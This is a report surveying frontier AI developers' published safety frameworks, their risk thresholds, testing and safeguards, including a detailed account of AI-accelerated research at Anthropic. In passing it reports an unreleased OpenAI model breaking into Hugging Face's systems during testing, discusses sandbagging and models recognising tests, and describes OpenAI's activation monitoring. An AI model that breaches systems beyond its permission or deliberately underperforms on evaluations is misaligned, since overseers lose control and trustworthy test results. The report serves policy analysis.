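# Published safety and governance plans of frontier AI developers: what they contain and whether they are adequate

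## What the companies have published, and who has published nothing

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, these three and several others have published documents on how they look for severe risks in their models and what they will do about them. The main document is the safety framework, a company's standing policy on how it finds, tests for and limits these risks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

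The frameworks cover large harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, includes any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Nearly all the frameworks cover weapons. The fear is that a model could give someone with basic scientific training enough help to make a known biological or chemical agent. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical weapons, and notes that a nuclear weapon would also require fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge. Cyberattack is another danger, and it is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them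 without a person guiding each step.

Companies' frameworks have covered loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, less consistently than other dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the most common dangers in the frameworks were biological weapons, cyberattack, and AI that automates AI research. Only some companies also considered models that copy themselves from server to server or deceive their developers. Meta's framework at that time covered only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons. By the middle of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies by outside experts, credited Meta with provisions on loss of control as well.

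These documents mostly don't cover everyday harms. Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, but METR's summary of the dangers each framework covers has no entry for self-harm.

### From a voluntary idea to a legal duty

METR proposed such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December, and most of its framework still dates from that month, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit that same month, and four more signed later. The commitments include a promise to publish a framework. Since 2026, California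 law has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### Five kinds of document

Companies publish a good deal besides frameworks, and the other texts do different jobs.

A system card accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has chapters on training data, use of the models inside OpenAI, their biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards, meaning measures that lower the chance or severity of harm. To check whether a company kept to the rules in its framework, a reader needs both the framework and the results reported in the system card.

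A risk report covers more ground, setting out a company's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose and why it accepts that risk. Anthropic introduced these reports on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier suggests why they might be needed. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a written argument about the risk that the model would commit sabotage. Evaluating such an argument takes more judgment than comparing a test score with a threshold, so the version of the policy now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has several pages of procedure on who outside the company may review a risk report, when, and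 with what access.

Research agendas set out the safety problems that a company plans to work on. Anthropic's, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains goals that the company can visibly meet or miss. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had met two of them by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both are real steps, but neither shows that any model became safer.

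Some of the documents that companies publish are proposals to governments, which bind nobody. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, OpenAI urges governments to require developers, and the firms that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) issued on 3 June is also a set of proposals to governments. Such texts matter here mainly because companies do not always keep them separate from their promises. For example, the first chapter of Anthropic's current policy makes recommendations for the whole industry, and later chapters cover Anthropic's own roadmap, risk reports and governance.

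### What a framework usually contains

METR's survey, the standard guide to what the frameworks contain, compared twelve of them on nine elements in its December 2025 edition. All twelve had safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the document. Eleven had security measures for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine had capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards. Nine had a timetable for testing, and nine had conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

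Fewer frameworks covered two points that could be expensive for a company. Eight had conditions for halting the development of a model, as opposed to its release. Seven dealt with elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. The gap on elicitation matters because a threshold protects nobody if a model falls below it only because testers made too little effort.

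METR recorded whether a framework has a passage on each subject, even if the passage is weak. For example, it counted xAI among the nine companies with conditions for holding back a release. Half a year later, after xAI had updated its framework, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. The twelve frameworks also differ in purpose. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, so it is hardly comparable to a document about pandemics.

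### Who has a framework in December 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It is fairly certain to be the current version, because METR's online index, *Published company policies*, still listed it as the latest in mid-November. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April, and Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* listed no newer version in July.

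OpenAI has two frameworks. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise one of them, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. On 1 September it was still applying the old thresholds to Astra, with a link to the 2025 version, and its system card of 17 November sorts capabilities into the same two levels, High and Critical. On that evidence, the 2025 text remains in force.

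The second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, came out on 28 May 2026 and explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) wrote the same day that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Harmful manipulation, such as covert interference in elections, is a risk category in the Frontier Governance Framework but is not one of the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks.

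The table's rows that end in December 2025 are based on METR's survey, and those that end in June 2026 are based on the Future of Life Institute's index. Meta's and xAI's frameworks appear under the names used in METR's survey.

| Developer | Framework | Version and date | Last confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 (rewrite announced) | November 2026 |
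| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Updated by June 2026 | June 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Updated by June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | In place by December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | In place by December 2025 | December 2025 |
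| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | In place by December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | In place by December 2025 | December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | In place by December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | In place by December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | In place by December 2025 | December 2025 |
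| Z.ai | None | | June 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None | | June 2026 |
| Mistral | No full framework | | June 2026 |

A year after METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, that is still the best-supported figure. The Future of Life Institute examined nine companies in 2026 and found none to add to METR's list. If no company has withdrawn its framework, twelve is a minimum, because California's law may have led others to publish.

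The Seoul promise is a stricter measure. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai. Z.ai and Mistral have therefore broken a promise by not publishing a framework, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek never signed.

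The Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no framework. It told Mistral to publish a "full" one, which may mean that Mistral has already published part of one. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its findings would not include anything the four companies have published since. A company without a published framework may still do safety work, but outsiders have no text against which to check its conduct. The Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai credit for its arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba Cloud for running safety work both in the team that builds its Qwen models and in a separate security team. They also thought that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation.

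### Principles, commitments, policies and plans

Even where a text exists, its sentences differ in how much anyone could hold a company to.

A principle is a view of how things ought to go. Anthropic writes, for example, that "risk governance in this rapidly evolving domain should be proportional, iterative, and exportable", and it is hard to imagine an event that would show the company had broken this principle.

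A commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct, and the company can break it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version before the 2026 rewrite, describes the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." unless measures are in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it introduced the rewrite.

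A policy is a standing rule for a class of cases. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has one for residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If that risk is above an acceptable level, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". Staff can tell from this rule which way to decide, but not who measures the risk, by what date, or how much risk is acceptable. Policies and commitments overlap, since a rule for staff becomes a promise to the public once the company publishes it.

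A plan states who will do what, when, by what means and how they will judge success. Few sentences in the frameworks include all of this. Amazon's framework says the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, but the sentence doesn't specify which safeguards or how the team will judge whether they work. xAI's framework introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones the company "may utilize".

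The best example is OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), which describes how the company now monitors its strongest models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The post specifies who should act, how and by when, but it doesn't say what rate of missed alarms would count as failure or name the person who may restart a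 paused run.

OpenAI wrote this procedure after an accident during testing, in which an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Preparedness Framework was in force at the time, but nobody was monitoring the model. Constantin, citing OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new procedure is not yet part of the framework. OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together, and on 18 November it set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in another post, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

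## What the plans count as dangerous, and how models are tested for it

The stronger safeguards in a framework take effect only if the company first decides that a model is dangerous. It reaches that decision in several steps, and an error at any of them can make a dangerous model look safe. First, it lists the dangers it will look for, describes how each could lead to harm, and sets a threshold at the level of ability where the harm becomes realistic. Then it tests the model, tries to draw out its full ability, allows some margin for what the tests may have missed, and judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

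### The list of dangers

Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for four dangers. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering known weapons and the other new ones. The third is sabotage by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The fourth is the automation of research in fields where sudden progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, weapons and AI itself. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one.

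OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to a list that already included weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. In April 2026 it merged its work on misalignment with its work on automated research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. Meta's framework now covers weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.

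OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it decides which capabilities count as dangerous. It has five criteria, and The Decoder reports that a capability must meet all of them. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

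Limiting a test-based framework to measurable dangers makes sense, but it leaves out those that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI puts these in separate research categories that have no thresholds. In April 2025 it listed long-range autonomy, models that copy themselves and adapt, the undermining of safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Leaving sandbagging without a threshold is awkward because a model that did it well would make the results in every other category unreliable.

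### Who does what with the model

To test for a danger, a company needs to specify who might use the model, for what, and what stops them today. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, while its upper threshold covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To design a new weapon, such a team would now have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. A model crosses the upper threshold if it can do that specialist's job, from design to release, for a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

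In its February 2025 framework, Meta instead started from the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, worked back to scenarios that could cause them, and asked whether a model would give an attacker something they lacked.

A scenario also needs a baseline for measuring how much a model helps an attacker. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares its own with the tools available in 2021. Fixed dates are a strength because a company that compared each of its models with its competitors' latest release could say that each one added little help, even as the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

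### Thresholds for biological weapons, side by side

The table puts the five companies' thresholds in plain words. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow their 2025 frameworks, which all three have since updated.

| Developer | Threshold | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Upper: replaces a scarce specialist in creating a new weapon | Words |
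| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | Words |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Words |
| Meta (February 2025) | High: significantly helps someone towards a catastrophic scenario. Critical: makes possible a catastrophe that would not be possible without it | Words |
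| xAI (August 2025) | The released model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Number on a benchmark |

The thresholds stated in words all depend on a term such as "significantly" or "meaningful", so two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed one. xAI's numerical threshold is much easier to check, but it measures how often a model answers restricted queries, while the other thresholds concern what a model is able to do. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass xAI's test even if it answered 40 of every thousand restricted queries.

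OpenAI explains that a capability at its High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at its Critical level could open new routes.

### How much risk is acceptable

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, while a risk threshold is defined by how likely and how severe a harm can be before the company considers it unacceptable. Likelihood and severity are usually multiplied to give the expected harm.

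Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can help an amateur make a known pathogen. Each year 20 people try to use it for an attack, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and 2% of those succeed. That makes 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years. If an attack kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 200 deaths a year. If the company then improves its safeguards so that only 0.1% of the attackers get past them, the expected harm falls to 4 deaths a year.

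In both cases, the model has the same ability, which is above the capability threshold. A company with a limit of 10 expected deaths a year would hold the model back if it expected 200 and release it if it expected 4. A company with only a capability threshold knows it needs safeguards, but it hasn't said whether either number of deaths would be too many.

If all 20 attackers could get the same help from a competitor's model with weaker safeguards, this model's marginal risk (the risk it adds) would be close to zero, but the expected number of deaths worldwide would be no lower. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small.

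None of the thresholds in the table includes a probability of harm. xAI called its limit a risk acceptance criterion, but the limit sets only one of the factors in a calculation like the one above. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but according to the commentary on version 3.1, the framework still relies on internal judgment. Medical device makers, by comparison, must write down their criteria for acceptable risk in advance.

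Anthropic describes the result in words in its risk reports. The company raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This shows that the assessed risk rose, but without a number, readers can't tell whether "low" is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million, which would justify very different decisions.

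### Choosing the tests

To judge whether a model could help novices build a weapon, companies test it on related tasks, such as answering hard questions about virology or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They rely on this indirect evidence because it would be unethical to give novices the model and see whether they manage to build a weapon.

The frameworks give little detail about which tests determine whether a model counts as dangerous. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on this. Its first policy specified tests in advance, but the company dropped that approach in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of its tests either. Google DeepMind uses what it calls early-warning evaluations,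 with an alert level that a model is meant to trigger before it reaches the actual threshold. xAI's 2025 framework was the most specific, naming public benchmarks that included one on practical virology.

A good reason to leave the choice of tests open is that tests quickly become too easy. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August 2026. Models were scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. But a company that picks its tests after training a model can unintentionally choose ones that give a convenient answer. A framework could guard against this by requiring the company to record its tests, and what result would count as crossing the threshold, before anyone sees the scores.

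### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation can include letting the model reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), giving it tools, or keeping the best of many attempts (best-of-N). If a model solves a task on one try in ten, and its tries are independent, it has about a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked these two techniques. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the omission shows that a company with a detailed framework can still leave out basic steps.

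Under Anthropic's first policy, testers would use 1% of computing power for elicitation. The October 2024 version replaced the number with a general requirement to match the effort attackers could be expected to make. In version 3.4, the word "elicitation" appears only in the list of past changes, and the company instead promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. OpenAI's more specific framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, so that safety training doesn't hide the model's capabilities. By METR's count, Google DeepMind and Meta also cover elicitation, but xAI does not.

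A model that knows it is being tested could behave better than usual or perform below its ability, and more effort by testers, such as better prompting, may not reveal either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### The margin for error and the final judgment

Models improve between tests, so a model just under a threshold in March may be over it in June. To allow for this, Anthropic's tests were originally supposed to show that a model would stay under the threshold even with six times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company tested again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so the buffer was larger than the growth expected between tests.

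The idea was sound, but Anthropic could not carry it out. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, and it relied on rough predictions instead. In October 2024 it replaced the number with "informal estimates" of how far further progress would take a model, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise margin. That is probably true, but without a stated margin nobody can check whether Anthropic is keeping to one.

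At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report. Much depends on whether a developer has to show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. OpenAI gave this warning before it was sure. It had reached its conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and the views of experts, and eleven days later it still described the evidence as preliminary.

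Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. But Anthropic's current threshold for automated research counts as met only "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. This difference matters most when the evidence is weak, because a company will then treat a model as dangerous if it has to rule the danger out, but as safe if it has to establish the danger.

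### When the tests happen, and who runs them

A company can test a model during training, before its own staff start to use it, or before public release. Waiting until just before public release is less reassuring than it once seemed, because companies now use their strongest models internally for months beforehand, and because the accident at Hugging Face happened during a test.

Anthropic at first tested every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. Version 3.4 of its plan sets deadlines for publishing instead of testing. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, describing the situation at a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also publish an analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

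Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. Staff could therefore be using such a model for weeks before outsiders hear about these risks, and longer if the company is slow to make the determination. But the August report describes a review before internal use, so Anthropic's practice goes further than these deadlines require.

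OpenAI's framework mainly covers tests before release, although the company assessed Astra well before it was ready to release the model and has since added monitoring during training. Google DeepMind repeats its early-warning tests, and the alert level is supposed to leave enough room for a model to improve between rounds. METR found a passage on testing frequency in Meta's framework but none in xAI's.

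The companies run most of these tests themselves. Anthropic's policy provides for tests by outside parties "as appropriate", which lets the company decide when to use them.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

In autumn 2026, outsiders examined Anthropic's threshold for automated research unusually thoroughly. The threshold is meant to catch the point where AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds it up further. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition caused disagreement.

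A dramatic acceleration requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

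In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic has revised this wording twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April the company clarified that it meant the progress of AI itself. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because the trend might simply continue without speeding up. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

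Anthropic's evidence was also hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that the case in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

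The private version's estimate was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

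METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR had much less access for its October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal report.

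METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). At double speed, models would improve about as much between two risk reports six months apart as they previously did in a year.

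Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up.

The same day, METR concluded that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

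Anthropic had just told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

### How the wording decides the answer

METR, Cotra and Anthropic gave different answers within a week, in large part because they were measuring different things. The table lists several measures of the acceleration at Anthropic.

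| What is compared | Estimate | At least double? |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 (Kwa) | 8 times | Yes |
| Output of each researcher, staff's own estimate (Cotra) | About 12 times | Yes |
| Growth in capability scores, Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny) | 1.9 times | Just under |
| The same, with other developers' models included (Bot Mutiny) | 1.4 times | No |

The figures for code and researchers are much higher because progress depends only partly on labour. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) instead of threefold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace takes nine times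 the labour. Cotra makes a similar calculation, allows for good ideas getting harder to find, and arrives at roughly 10 times. Kwa (2026) is more cautious and infers from the growth in code only that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Even that would cross the threshold under the reading that Anthropic rejected in April.

The scores are closer to what Anthropic says it means, but they don't establish whether overall progress has doubled. The figure of 1.9 comes from the company's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the rise to the inclusion of unreleased models. The policy also refers to overall capabilities,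 while METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks. If models are improving more slowly at messy work, overall progress may not have doubled.

Cotra's summary also leaves out one of the policy's conditions, the comparison with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without AI. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra unit, progress without AI would be 1.2 units a year, and 2 is only about 1.7 times that. On METR's central estimates, then, observed progress has not quite crossed the threshold, though those estimates are far too uncertain to put much weight on the result. The word "expect" also makes the precise figure less important, since a company that sees progress at nearly double speed and thinks it will accelerate further can reasonably say that it expects a doubling. So I would not call Anthropic's statement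 of 10 November an evasion.

The same facts would be classified differently under OpenAI's thresholds. A model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The effect on Anthropic's researchers would probably meet that threshold easily. Critical requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A doubling is well short of that fivefold speedup.

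In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. The test in its 2025 framework was whether AI was making progress "substantially" faster than in the past. The framework gave no figure, so the company had to decide for itself what would count.

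A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both accounts could be true if progress would have slowed without AI. Under the wording Anthropic adopted in July, AI that only kept progress from slowing would not cross the threshold, however much of the work it was doing.

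## What the plans promise once a model is judged dangerous

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards, and the safeguards required can depend on the danger. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level for biological and chemical weapons needs tighter security, plus protection against misuse before public release. A model at the High level for cyberattack needs the same safeguards, plus protection against its own misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. A model at the High level for self-improvement needs only tighter security. The framework specifies no safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI must stop development until it has written some.

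### Measures, outcomes and intentions

The wording of a company's promise affects what outsiders can later check. Some promises name a specific measure that the company says it will have in place, such as OpenAI's requirement that employees log in with multi-factor authentication. An auditor can establish whether such a measure exists, but it may still do little good.

A required outcome is a result that the company must achieve by whatever means it chooses. For example, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a dangerous model. Requiring an outcome is closer to what the public cares about, and it lets engineers replace a safeguard with a better one. But outsiders can't check whether the company has achieved the outcome unless they know how it measures the risk and how much risk it accepts.

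An intention describes what a company expects or hopes to do. Anthropic published a long list of planned safeguards in October 2024 and called the descriptions "non-binding", so it could have dropped any of them without breaking a promise.

The table sorts the main promises this way. The rows for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on their 2025 frameworks, which both companies have since updated.

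| Developer | Before public release | Protection of weights | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filters, monitoring and vetted access (intention, 2024); published argument about the risk (named measure, 2026) | Protection against most attackers (required outcome, 2025) | Published analysis within 30 days if a model could pose much greater risks (named measure, 2026) |
| OpenAI | Risk "sufficiently" minimised (required outcome) | List of security practices (named measures) | Safeguards against misalignment at the High level for cyberattack (required outcome) |
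| Google DeepMind | Risk reduced to a manageable level (required outcome) | Recommended security level for each threshold (intention) | Risk reduced to a manageable level, for models that speed up AI research (required outcome) |
| Meta | Risk reduced to "moderate" (required outcome) | Protection against hacking and theft (required outcome) | Access only for a small group (named measure) |

### Access, refusals and monitoring

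OpenAI can argue in three ways that malicious users will not cause severe harm. It can show that these users cannot get the help they want, for example because the model refuses, that monitoring will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only people who will not misuse the model have access to it. OpenAI must make at least one of these arguments for each plausible route to harm that it knows of.

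The framework gives examples of measures that could support each argument, such as filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, blocking unsafe requests automatically and verifying customers' identity. But OpenAI warns against reading the examples as a "definitive checklist". It could drop any of them and still keep its promise if it judged the remaining risk small enough.

Before April 2025, OpenAI judged safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. For monitoring, this could mean measuring how many harmful requests the monitors catch, how many of their alarms are false, and how quickly human reviewers act. The company is supposed to choose a measurement and an "efficacy threshold" for every safeguard, but the framework doesn't include any thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote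 its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify the level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders could easily check for the announcement, but only OpenAI would know how it had judged the overall risk.

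Anthropic's plan of October 2024 describes four layers of protection. The first is access controls, which match safeguards to the type of user, with a vetting process to decide which partners, such as safety testers, may have looser ones. In the second, classifiers (models trained to recognise dangerous content) check requests and answers in real time. In the third, slower classifiers check the exchange more thoroughly, and a model that needs little compute passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The fourth is a rapid-response procedure for finding and fixing weaknesses in the other three.

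This is a good description of how the safeguards would fit together, though it is more than two years old. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around the roadmap and the risk reports, and moved the notes on its safety levels to an appendix. Readers can check whether a report came out on time and what safeguards it describes, but they may still disagree about whether those safeguards are enough.

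Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required the company to prepare a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

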